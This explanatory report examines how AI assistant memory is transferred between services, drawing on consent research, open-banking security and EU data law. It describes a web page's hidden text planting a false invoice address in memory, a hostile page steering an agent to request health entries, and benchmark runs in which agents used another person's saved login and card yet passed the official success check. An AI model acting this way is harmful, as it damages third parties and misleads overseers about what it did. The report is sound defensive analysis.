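Mara has the best chance of noticing the error about the anxiety disorder, because it is a false statement about her own health. In interviews by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, participants were uneasy about what an assistant could infer about them, and some wanted to see each inference and the system's confidence in it. However, Mara might recognise the subject but still miss the error, reading "has an anxiety disorder" as a clumsy summary of something she said and leaving it.

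The invoice address is harder to recognise. Mara would have to compare it with the correct one or notice that she had never supplied it. She might not notice, because people forget what they have done with their accounts. If a third of Google users with connected apps couldn't remember authorising one of them, she could easily assume that she had typed this address during some forgotten task. Some participants in that study were suspicious of unfamiliar apps, but an assistant might reasonably have an address for invoices.

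Mara won't catch the entry about her sister's divorce by checking the list for errors, because the entry is true. One participant in the study by Xu, Ding and colleagues pointed out that a label such as "personal identifying" encourages users to think only about themselves. An instruction to "check your personal information" could likewise lead Mara to overlook her sister's.

The evidence on the unreleased product is mixed. People like an assistant to remember their work, and one of the 15 participants kept professional information in memory to avoid having to explain it again. But some of the Chinese interviewees withheld unpublished papers and research projects from assistants. Mara might therefore recognise the product as confidential if the screen reminded her that another company would receive it.

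All this evidence is indirect. A limited search in December 2026 found no experiment that measured how many false or confidential entries people detect on a memory import screen.

### Interface designs that might help

Xu, Ding and colleagues tested an alternative to checking entries one by one. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wished it would forget, and sorted them into 15 categories, such as health, finances, legal proceedings and emotional vulnerability. Their prototype, FENCE, lets a user select categories once. A small model checks each message, and conversations in a selected category stay out of memory unless the user makes an exception. A banner shows which category triggered the protection.

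The 15 participants did the same task with FENCE and with conventional memory controls, in varying order.

| Rating | Median with conventional controls | Median with FENCE | Adjusted p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.038 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.036 |
| Understanding of what the system saves and why | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.028 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.288 |

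The p value for effort was not below 0.05, the usual threshold for treating a difference as unlikely to be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that FENCE reduced effort. The third row is the most relevant to informed consent, and 12 of the 15 participants gave FENCE the higher rating. But they were rating their own understanding of a system the researchers had built. The Australian recall method would be a stricter test, because participants could feel well informed and still answer incorrectly.

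Categories on an import screen could draw attention to a few of the 40 lines. Health would cover the anxiety disorder, and legal proceedings would probably cover the divorce. A category for identifying information would mark the false address, but it would mark a genuine one too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model for finding sensitive categories on a benchmark of 1,300 messages, detected 94.4% of the labels that researchers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it applied didn't match the researchers' labels. Most of the messages were sensitive by design, so the share of false alarms could be higher on Mara's mostly routine list.

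A default can protect people who never open the settings. Xu, Ding and colleagues describe a setting that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, which keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory. If it also applies to imports, it might exclude the anxiety entry without Mara having to notice it. Anthropic's public description doesn't mention adverse life events or career-sensitive information, so the divorce and the product might still be imported. The default could also exclude an allergy she wants the assistant to remember.

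Item-by-item selection gives the user more control but demands more attention. The Data Standards Body's *Consumer Experience Standards* let Australians consent to whole groups of data, although its consultation and research had indicated a need for finer choices. In 2024, the government proposed letting people give several consents with one action, FST Media reported in *Govt promises CDR 'reset'*. The Financial Rights Legal Centre (2024), which represents consumers, opposed both this and the preselection of options, arguing that the scheme already placed too much of the burden of online safety on individuals. An import button that accepts 40 preselected entries combines bundled consent with preselection.

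A reasonable compromise would be to let users approve routine preferences as a group and ask them about other entries separately. Mara could approve British English, the cello and the ban on bullet points together. She would then answer separate questions about whether the invoice address is hers, whether a doctor diagnosed the anxiety disorder, and whether she has permission to share the other two entries. Four specific questions are more manageable than 40 identical tick boxes, but a classifier would first have to identify which four entries to ask about.

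Layered notices, which put a short summary first and the details behind a link, also need testing for memory transfers. The summary should include the recipient, the retention period and the way to undo the transfer, since most people don't read an app's full terms. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest showing the origin of each memory and holding new entries until the user approves them. Both ideas respond to what their interviewees wanted, but the researchers didn't test either one.

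Showing people their own data at the moment of use can change how they think about it. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a privacy panel inside a chatbot, and at least seven said it made them think more about privacy or become more cautious. One hadn't realised "how much data I was feeding the chatbots". These comments show greater awareness, but they don't establish that it lasts or improves decisions.

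Reminders could help people manage access that continues after they approve it. In the study by Balash and colleagues, about four in five participants with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them, but after seeing the apps' permissions, 95% wanted a reminder at least once a year. In the researchers' statistical model, participants were also 5.9 times as likely to want to keep an app's access if they had used the app recently. This supports the researchers' suggestion to end unused access automatically, since many people would agree with the result but few would remove the access themselves.

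Before the import button becomes active, a comprehension check could ask Mara who will receive the entries and how she can delete them. Researchers could test this check by adding a few false entries to people's own memory lists and counting how many of those entries people remove with and without it. The same experiment could compare a plain list with one that shows where each entry came from.

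## Checking who asks for the memory and who receives it

A user who understands a transfer can still send her memory to an impostor, because a consent screen doesn't prove who is requesting the memory. Somebody has to answer four separate questions before a provider releases it.

| Question | How open banking answers it | What happens when Mara pastes a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the user? | The customer logs in at the bank with two factors | The old assistant answers whoever is using the open session |
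| Is this the application it claims to be? | The application presents a certificate | Mara judges by the website's appearance and address |
| What may it do? | An access token limits the data and the period | The new assistant gets everything in the text |
| Is the recipient fit to hold the data? | A regulator authorises and supervises the firm | Nobody checks except Mara |

Passing one check doesn't mean a request would pass the others. For example, a thief with Mara's password would pass the first, and a genuine company with careless security would pass the second.

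### From shared passwords to access tokens

Early budgeting applications relied on screen scraping. The customer gave the application her bank username and password, and it logged in as she would and copied the figures from the pages. This did not require the bank's cooperation, which mattered because banks had little reason to help competitors.

The bank could not tell the application from the customer. The application could do anything she could do after logging in, including things she had never agreed to. To stop one application, she had to change her password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at the application's company could expose the bank passwords of all its customers.

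Regulators responded by requiring banks to provide a separate means of access. In 2017, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common programming interface, which opened in January 2018. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive gave licensed firms a right of access, but its technical standards still allow a form of scraping. If a bank's interface fails, a firm may use the customer's login page, provided it identifies itself to the bank.

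### The authorisation flow

Suppose Mara connects a budgeting application to her bank. The details vary between countries, but a typical flow has seven steps:

1. The application tells the bank which data it wants, such as balances and a year of transactions, and for how long.
2. It sends Mara to the bank's own website or phone app.
3. The bank checks her identity.
4. The bank shows her the request, and she chooses the accounts and approves.
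5. The bank sends her back to the application with a short-lived code that works only once.
6. The application exchanges the code for an access token over a direct connection to the bank, proving its own identity as it does so.
7. It presents the token with each request, and the bank returns only the data that the token covers.

The code in step 5 passes through Mara's browser or phone, where hostile software might intercept it. Many systems therefore add a secret that only the application has. Before step 2, the application generates a random value *v* and computes

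c = H(v)

H is again a hash function, and working back from *c* to *v* is practically impossible. The application sends *c* with the original request and reveals *v* only in step 6. The bank hashes *v* and compares the result with *c*. Someone who has stolen the code can't complete the exchange without *v*.

In this flow, step 3 concerns the user, step 6 the application, and step 7 what the application may do. None of the seven steps shows whether the company will look after the data, which is the fourth question.

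### Two factors, bound tokens and registers

The two-factor check that European rules require in step 3 is called strong customer authentication. The factors must be of different kinds: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). They must also be independent, so that stealing one doesn't expose the other. How often the bank must repeat the check affects consent more than identity.

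Online payments have an additional rule called dynamic linking. The code that approves a payment is valid only for a specific amount and payee, and the customer has to see both. If malware changes the payee, the code stops working. Memory transfers could similarly tie Mara's approval to the recipient and to a hash of the exact entries. An approval for the 12 entries about her work would then not work for sending all 40, or for sending the 12 to another company. She could still approve a false entry, since the link only protects the displayed entries from being changed.

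If the token in step 7 is a bearer token, anyone who holds it can use it. A sender-bound token contains a hash of the application's certificate or public key. The application has to prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. This doesn't help if the thief controls the application's server, where the key is also available.

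The certificate in turn has to belong to a real firm. EU certificates for open banking carry the firm's name, its authorisation number, the national regulator and the services it may offer. A certificate can remain valid after the regulator has withdrawn the authorisation, so a careful bank also checks a register of authorised firms. Such a register is the most obvious thing missing from memory transfers, because no regulator licenses companies to receive a person's assistant memory.

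### The evidence on fraud

The available figures link strong authentication to lower fraud rates, but they come from payments. The 2024 *Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.3 billion in 2022. Payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially card payments. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the area, where strong authentication may not be required.

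These comparisons are between kinds of payment that also differ in other ways. Banks may skip the check for payments they consider low-risk, which should make strong authentication look less effective than it is. On the other hand, cross-border card payments were riskier to begin with. The figures are also weak evidence about customers whom a fraudster persuades to approve a payment, because those customers pass the check.

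There is even less evidence on the effects of moving from scraping to tokens. European banks introduced dedicated interfaces, certificates and stronger logins at around the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. Copying data is also harder to detect than payment fraud, because someone will report missing money, but a customer may never find out that an application copied and sold her transactions. The same is true of a copied memory file. The argument for tokens therefore depends mainly on what they make impossible, such as using a budgeting application's stored login to change the customer's password.

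### Impostors who use data rights

A thief can avoid the login by writing to the company and asking for the data. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data and normally requires the company to answer within a month. A company with reasonable doubts about who is asking may request more information, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method of proof.

In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested how companies check who is asking for personal data. With Knerr's agreement, Pavur wrote to 150 companies in her name to request her data, using a new email address and basic details about her. Of the 83 companies known to hold data about her, 24% sent it without verifying who had asked. Another 16% asked for easily forged proof, which Pavur didn't supply, and 39% asked for strong proof. A further 3% misread the request and deleted her account. Pavur received data that included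 Knerr's US social security number and some old passwords.

Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) used more active deception in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, impersonating people with forged documents and publicly available information, for instance from social media. Of 55 organisations in finance, retail, entertainment and other fields, 15 (27%) gave them full access to the person's data, including financial transactions and location histories.

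The two rates are similar, but neither estimates how often a random company would fail. Pavur and Knerr's study involved only one victim, and her partner knew her well. But a jealous partner or a relative would have the same advantage, and might want to read an assistant's memory more than a professional thief would.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR "Right of Access" Policies*, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022) returned to 40 organisations after giving them two years to improve. They found that 53% of the previously vulnerable organisations hadn't corrected their policies, and that 27% of those that had resisted before had potentially weakened theirs, which suggests that warnings weren't enough. All three studies predate assistant memory, and none tested the companies that now offer it.

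An assistant provider can require the user to log in before it releases the memory, which is safer than deciding from a written request whether the sender is the user. It still needs a procedure for people who have lost access to their accounts, and an impostor would use that procedure. Requiring a passport from everyone isn't a good solution either, because the provider would then have to protect all the passport copies it collected.

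### Pasted summaries and connected stores

Someone who finds Mara's assistant open on her laptop can paste in a competitor's published import prompt and have all 40 entries within a minute, including the supposed anxiety disorder and her sister's divorce, without having to impersonate her in a letter. The assistant receives the prompt as an ordinary message in a session that Mara opened. A full archive is somewhat better protected when the provider emails the download link, but not if her email is also open on the laptop.

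The old provider could ask for a password or fingerprint when it receives a request for everything in memory. This check would rarely interrupt the user's own work, but it would be hard to enforce because an intruder could ask for the entries one subject at a time.

The two companies' systems never connect, so neither company checks the other, and the old provider can't warn Mara if the site asking for her memory is imitating a well-known assistant.

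The authorisation flow applies again when an application connects to a shared memory store, if the store uses it. The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional, and a memory server that runs on the user's own computer may accept connections from any program that can reach it. Even when an application has a proper token, the memory's protection depends heavily on which permissions the token carries.

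| Permission | Why Mara's bookkeeping application might want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice entries | To address an invoice | It learns who her clients are |
| Read the whole store | To avoid asking again | It also learns about her health and her sister |
| Add entries | To record that a client has paid | It plants a false fact for her other assistants |
| Change or delete entries | To correct an old address | It replaces a correct address or removes a warning |

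Reading and writing create different risks, so one approval shouldn't cover both. An application with read-only access can leak Mara's memory but can't change the information her other assistants use. With write-only access, it could misdirect her payments by adding a false address, even though it can't see her secrets. Some proposed memory formats already separate these permissions with capability tokens, but a connector with a single "allow access to memory" button doesn't let her approve them separately.

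A memory store can narrow an application's request before granting it. According to W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-07-22* (2025), a participant in a July 2025 web standards meeting complained that a transcription service wanted access to all his calendars to show him notes from a single meeting. Lisa Dusseault, the Data Transfer Initiative's chief technology officer, replied that the calendar provider could add its own page to the authorisation flow and let him choose which calendars to share. A photo service could likewise filter out pictures of passports and medical records unless the user decided otherwise. A memory store that followed this advice would leave out health entries and entries about other people by default, even if the application asked for them.

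### One person's access, another person's task

An agent can pass every check described so far and still use its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from a case Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

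An assistant with shared memory can become a confused deputy even when nobody tries to trick it. Suppose Mara and her colleague Theo share a studio assistant. The assistant stores Theo's airline login while working for him, then retrieves it when Mara asks to move her flight. If the assistant uses that login, it may move Theo's flight instead of hers.

The first stage of this failure is retrieval. MemLeak, an October 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's entries and returns those of another user. In Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the summary of the study lists three controls that could each block this path in experiments with synthetic users. The operator can divide the store by user, filter the search by owner, or check the owner of each entry before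 the model sees it. Lin and colleagues express the requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

Here R is the retrieval function, *q* is the query, π is the person asking, and scope(m) is the set of people allowed to see entry *m*. For any query, R may return only entries that π is allowed to see.

The rule has to hold for every way of reaching an entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MemClaw, a memory service already in commercial use. MemClaw kept different customers' data apart, but within one customer's store, an agent with restricted access could fetch an entry outside its permission by supplying the entry's identifier. The software identified the calling agent but did not use the result to restrict access. The operator fixed this during the study. Design documents alone wouldn't have revealed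 the fault, which is a good reason to test live services.

The people who review entries need separate access too. In memorywire, the memory format described earlier, an operator working for one agent can't approve or delete another agent's entries by guessing their identifiers. But all operators use the same access key for the review screen, so it doesn't isolate them from one another, as Munirathinam acknowledges.

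Shared memory is useful enough that people will accept some of this risk. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents that serve several users, adding private and shared memory made the agents' work 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more complete. It also raised the rate at which information became visible to people who shouldn't see it from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. *AIM* (2026) tries to keep the benefit by sorting entries into private ones that only their owner can retrieve and public ones that everybody can. This protects Mara only if the classifier labels her sister's divorce as private.

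Households face a simpler version of the problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that shared accounts can expose one person's prompts to other users, and that a shared voice assistant can reveal a sensitive remark to the next person who asks about it. Authentication doesn't help when several people legitimately use the same login.

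### From a retrieved login to a changed account

Retrieving another person's entry doesn't always cause harm. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated three events: another user's login reaches the model (E), the agent acts with it (B), and that user's account changes (S). In their test environment, the third can't happen without the second, or the second without the first, so

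P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

In one experiment, a shared store held 763 logins from 99 simulated users. In the main set-up, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the applications that a task required. The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used one in none of 60 runs when the entries read like notes from past sessions, and in three of 60 when they read like facts about the current user.

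A stress test gave very different results. The researchers replaced one of the user's logins with another person's valid login, left the rest of the memory accurate, and varied only the wording. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account.

| Model | Plain record, no owner | Note about a past session, no owner | Same note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 9 | 0 |
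| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 18 | 0 |

With plain records, GPT-5.4 used the wrong account in 28 of 35 runs and changed it in 13. Since the login was always present, the formula gives

1 × 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.37

The last two columns differ only in whether the note names the owner. Across all paired runs, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305. Putting the name in a tag at the end of a plain record was less reliable. It eliminated misuse by Grok, but gpt-oss-120b still misused the record in 28 of 35 runs.

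The stress test shows what can happen in a bad case, but its rates don't estimate how often that case arises. Misuse almost disappeared when the user's own login was also in memory. Clear ownership slightly reduced task completion when the memory contained no errors, by three to five tasks per model.

Ordinary success scores can hide this failure. In 29 runs, an agent used another person's account and still passed the official test for completing the task. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card. Agents seldom checked whose account they had entered. In the earlier round of tests, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the profile in only 5 of 116 runs after logging in with someone else's details.

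The most worrying result for memory transfers is that much of the misuse returned when So and colleagues named the current user as the owner of the other person's login. An import could make the same mistake. If Mara exports the studio assistant's memory and her new assistant labels every line as hers, it will label Theo's airline login as Mara's. The researchers conclude that the owner's name must come from an authenticated source, and they treat wording as a second layer behind access control. Passwords shouldn't be in a memory export, but mislabeling could also attribute Theo's address or allergy to Mara.

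### The Data Trust Registry

These controls protect memory inside a store. Once it leaves, the fourth question becomes the important one. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has built a partial substitute for the bank regulator's register, called the Data Trust Registry. It announced the registry in October 2025, after finding that each large platform vetted outside companies in its own way (DTI, 2025). DTI estimated that a start-up that wanted to import wedding photos from several services could spend a couple of years on their separate procedures. One platform might approve a company that another had rejected.

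The registry reviews a company once and publishes the result. Its criteria cover proof of the company's identity, its jurisdiction, its data security, what it tells users, and how it obtains their authorisation. There are two levels.

| Level | Suitable for | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-sensitive personal data | Organisation details, identification of the service, a privacy policy, secure communication |
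| 2 | More sensitive personal data | All of the above, an outside security audit, stronger authentication, continued protection of the data |

An assistant's memory would need Level 2, given how often it contains health information.

When a service asks for authorisation to receive Mara's data, the company holding the data looks up the service's entry in the registry and checks that the request comes from the service's verified internet domain. The company may keep a copy of the entry for an hour or a day, so a service just removed from the registry could continue to receive data for that long.

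In April 2026, DTI (2026) declared the pilot complete and opened the registry to all applicants. It says the pilot far exceeded its goal of enrolling at least ten companies. Some early participants are also DTI affiliates, including Fabric, which reached Level 2. Meta, a founding member of DTI, uses the registry's results when deciding who gets access to its data transfer interfaces. This uptake shows that companies find the registry useful, but not that it has kept data away from a dishonest recipient. Nobody has published a comparison of accredited and unaccredited companies.

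When she presented the project, Dusseault acknowledged that a sound company can change its plans after approval, be sold, or suffer a break-in. Her example of failed vetting was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that collected data about Facebook users and their friends. The consultancy had passed Facebook's review process, and users had given consent. The registry collects complaints about a company, issues a warning and then removes it, but removal comes after the damage. Dusseault argued that a nonprofit can remove a company more easily than a platform can, because a platform might appear to be shutting out a rival.

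Platforms also have a motive of their own for using an outside registry. Dusseault explained that they can tell users that the registry, not the platform, vetted the destination. Whether this would shift responsibility for a loss is a legal question. Relying on the registry could also weaken a platform's incentive to watch for misuse itself.

Agents complicate these checks because the requester may be software acting for a user. Several projects now give agents their own identities, and Estonia lets them obtain official digital ones. DTI's *What–or whom–do you trust?* (2026) argues that the company or person legally responsible for the agent matters more than the agent, since only they can adopt a privacy policy and answer for breaking it. This is sensible, but it works less well when someone runs an open-source agent at home, because the responsible person is the user and there is no company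 to audit.

DTI treats the user's authorisation as a separate question that still has to be settled for each transfer. Accrediting a company doesn't establish that a particular agent acts for Mara, that she asked for this transfer, or that the agent is still following her instructions. DTI lists impersonation and manipulation among the risks of agents that request data. It is still working out how to extend the registry to transfers between AI services.

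An access token could settle part of this by naming both Mara and the agent acting for her, which an existing OAuth extension allows. The memory store could then refuse any agent she had never authorised. But a hostile web page could still cause her genuine bookkeeping agent to request her health entries. The request would pass the checks on identity, because Mara's login was real, the token is valid, and the company behind the agent is accredited. It would fail only if the token didn't cover health entries, or if the store asked Mara before releasing them and she refused.

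## Legal duties and liability when a transfer causes harm

A memory transfer can pass every identity check and still include a false entry or one that somebody shared in confidence. The legal questions are then which data a company must hand over and who is liable for any harm. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules before AI assistants had persistent memory, so the rules cover it unevenly.

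### Provided and inferred data

In the EU, the main duty to hand over data comes from Article 20 of the GDPR, *Right to data portability*. It lets people receive the personal data they have "provided to a controller" in a structured, machine-readable format and pass them to another controller. A controller is the company or person that decides why and how to process the data. People can also ask the first controller to send the data directly to the second, if technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, which probably covers most consumer assistant accounts. The controller usually can't charge a fee.

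How much memory must be transferred depends on which data count as "provided" by the user. The most detailed official interpretation is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised 2017). The Working Party represented the EU's data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines. They cover data that a person knowingly supplied, such as a postal address, and data that a company observed while the person used a service, such as a search history. They exclude anything the company created by analysing those data, including the results of personalisation and profiling. *Data portability in a data-driven world* similarly distinguishes raw data, which people provide or companies observe, from generated data, which companies derive or infer.

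These guidelines don't bind the courts. In The Privacy Advisor's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation*, a European Commission spokesperson worried that they went beyond what lawmakers had agreed. Their inclusion of observed data was especially controversial.

A user's own messages to an assistant clearly count as data the user provided. Memory entries are harder to classify because a model wrote them. One company could treat "writes British English" as a shortened version of the user's instruction, while another could argue that the whole memory profile results from personalisation and exclude it.

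| Mara's entry | Where it came from | Does Article 20 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| British English | Her own instruction | Probably |
| Unreleased product | Her work on a presentation | Only as far as it concerns her, and her employer's trade secrets may limit the right |
| Sister's divorce | Her own messages | Probably, with limits on how the new company may use it |
| Anxiety disorder | The model's inference | No, but it covers the questions behind the inference |
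| Invoice address | Hidden text on a web page | Unclear |

Excluding inferences from the transfer gives Mara little protection, because the old company would still have to hand over the questions, and the new assistant could infer the anxiety disorder from them again. The GDPR's separate right of access lets her find out what the old company inferred, but it doesn't include a transfer to another company.

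A company can apply the distinction only if it knows where each entry came from, and consolidation often removes that information. An entry's legal status can also change when it moves. According to the Working Party, the new company can treat data it receives through a portability request as provided by the user, who can then ask to move it again. So if the old company voluntarily included the entry about the anxiety disorder, Article 20 could cover that entry in the second assistant even if it did not in the first.

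Under the Data Transfer Initiative's broader principles, all 40 entries would move. The definition in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, by the initiative's director, Riley (2025), also covers personal data from other sources that the service links to a user and uses for personalisation, so Mara's false address would have to move too.

### Large platforms and social networks

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large online platforms, contains a stronger duty. It applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services. Article 6(9) requires them to give users free and effective portability of the data they provide or generate on those services, including continuous, real-time access. Users can also authorise another company to receive the data. If this duty applied to an assistant, it would work more like a shared memory store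 than a pasted summary.

The duty doesn't yet cover any standalone AI assistant. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists 23 designated services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and Windows, but no assistants. In October 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported a draft plan to add Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

The Commission could designate an assistant without a new law, because the DMA already lists virtual assistants as a type of service it can regulate. The Commission completed its first review of the DMA in April 2026, and its *DMA Review* says that it will assess whether certain AI services belong in this category. The review also says that the DMA already applies to AI features that are integral to a designated service. An AI feature built into Google Search might therefore be subject to the duty while the separate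 Gemini app is not. By June, large technology companies were giving EU enforcers user numbers for their assistants, according to *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026).

ChatGPT could also come under the DMA as a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), based on 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. The DSA deals with risks such as harm to public health and doesn't require memory portability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", provided OpenAI meets the DMA's thresholds. Even if designated, OpenAI could argue that the DMA's portability duty covers only data from searches, not memories from ordinary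 chats.

Designating a company as a gatekeeper also doesn't guarantee that people will use their right to transfer data. After two years of enforcement, about 40 outside developers had connected to the gatekeepers' data transfer interfaces, according to the European Commission.

In the United States, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires social media services to give users their data, including their network of contacts, in a format that is portable as far as technically feasible (Counsel Stack, *Data portability requirements*, 2026). It also requires social media companies to build interfaces through which users can share a common set of data between the services they choose (Counsel Stack, *Data interoperability requirements*, 2026). An assistant that holds private conversations wouldn't ordinarily count as a social media service,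 so the Act wouldn't help Mara move her 40 entries. The Data Transfer Initiative notes that legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws.

### The sender, the receiver and compensation

A company that transfers data at a user's request isn't responsible for what the recipient does with the data, according to the Article 29 Working Party, because the user chose the recipient. The sender should still take precautions, such as asking the user to confirm which data to send. It has no specific duty to check the data's quality before a transfer, but the GDPR requires it to keep personal data accurate. Mara's old provider therefore can't excuse a false entry just by pointing out that she asked for the export.

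The receiving company becomes a controller with its own duties. It must explain its purpose before the transfer and keep only the data it needs, and it may refuse the rest. In the guidelines' example, a budgeting service receives a customer's bank transactions and doesn't need to keep every detail once it has labelled the transactions. By the same reasoning, an assistant Mara uses only for work would have no good reason to keep an entry about her sister.

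Stricter limits apply to data about other people. The new company may process the entry about the sister if Mara keeps sole control of it and uses it only for personal purposes. The company may not use the entry for marketing or to build a profile of the sister. The guidelines also recommend tools that let users exclude other people's data from a transfer.

If a company breaks these rules, Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage as a result a right to compensation, including for distress. This could help Mara's sister as well as Mara, since the claimant doesn't have to be a customer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Austria's postal service that the claimant must show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

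Some of the burden of proof falls on the company. In another 2023 case, about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court ruled that a controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. An outside attack doesn't automatically excuse the controller, but it escapes liability if it proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 also lets a claimant recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then recover the others' shares from them. This rule is hard to apply to a memory transfer because each company can argue that its processing was separate. For example, the first company may have stored an address that the second used, perhaps a year later.

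### Refunds and insurance in open banking

In open banking, the bank refunds the customer for an unauthorised payment before the companies settle who was at fault. Under PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The customer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest. The bank must then refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority.

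The same applies if the payment went through a payment initiator, a firm that asks the bank to make a payment on the customer's behalf. The bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't need to work out which company's software failed. The bank then recovers the money from the initiator if the initiator was responsible. The initiator has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected its part of the process.

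Customers may still have to pay up to €50 if somebody uses their lost or stolen card or other means of payment. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence may have to bear the whole loss. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

A right to recover money from a small firm is worth little if the firm can't pay. PSD2 therefore requires payment initiators to carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. Firms that only read account data need it too, to cover unauthorised or fraudulent access to the data or use of them. The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines calculate the minimum cover as

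minimum cover = risk amount + activity amount + size amount

The risk amount depends on the claims against the firm over the past year and on how many payments it initiated or accounts it accessed. The activity amount can increase the total if the firm also runs other kinds of business. The size amount depends on the value of the payments the firm initiated or, for a data-access firm, on its number of customers. The guidelines apply lower percentages to higher bands of activity, so the required cover grows more slowly than the business. New firms use forecasts instead of past figures.

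Regulators could require similar insurance from companies that receive assistant memory, but they would need a formula that accounts for more than the number of customers, because a memory file full of health and legal details can do much more damage than one about writing style. Insurers would also have few past claims to work from, since the available evidence on memory poisoning doesn't identify any real user who lost money.

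PSD2's refund rule covers payments but not disclosures of data. If a budgeting application leaks a customer's transactions but no money leaves the account, the bank has nothing to refund. The customer has to claim compensation under the GDPR and prove the damage.

### Changes to bank rules in Europe and the United States

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on it in November 2025. The agreement includes a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026.

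The new regulation will make payment firms responsible for more kinds of fraud. For instance, customers can get a refund if a fraudster impersonates their bank and tricks them into approving a payment. Firms will also be liable for losses if they fail to put required fraud protections in place. The impersonation rule wouldn't help Mara, because nobody impersonated her bank. The bookkeeping page caused her own assistant to supply the wrong address.

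In the United States, the equivalent rules are in dispute. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would require banks to share these data with authorised companies free of charge. Banking groups and a Kentucky bank sued. The Bureau then decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule during that review.

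The dispute over liability is about who pays when a data-sharing company causes a loss. US law already requires banks to investigate unauthorised electronic transfers and limits how much consumers have to pay for them. The 2024 rule didn't create a new system for dividing losses between banks and the companies that receive data. Banks objected that they might have to refund customers after another company's security failure and then struggle to recover the money. The rule's supporters could answer that it let banks deny access over genuine security concerns, and that banks and data companies can divide losses by contract.

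Access fees are just as contentious. Banks want to recover the cost of building and protecting their interfaces, while budgeting and payment companies fear that fees will make their services unaffordable. JPMorgan Chase announced charges in 2025 and reached paid agreements with several data aggregators. PSD2, by contrast, lets licensed firms access accounts without a contract with the bank, so a bank can't require a fee for basic access.

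Assistant memory will raise the same question of who pays for transfers. A source provider bears the cost of a secure export, while a competitor gets much of the benefit. If the provider could set its own fee for direct transfers, it could make leaving expensive without refusing a request. Article 20 generally rules out charging the user, but it doesn't cover every commercial arrangement for continuing access.

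### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Information doesn't count as a product, so the directive covers the assistant that reads Mara's memory file but not the file itself.

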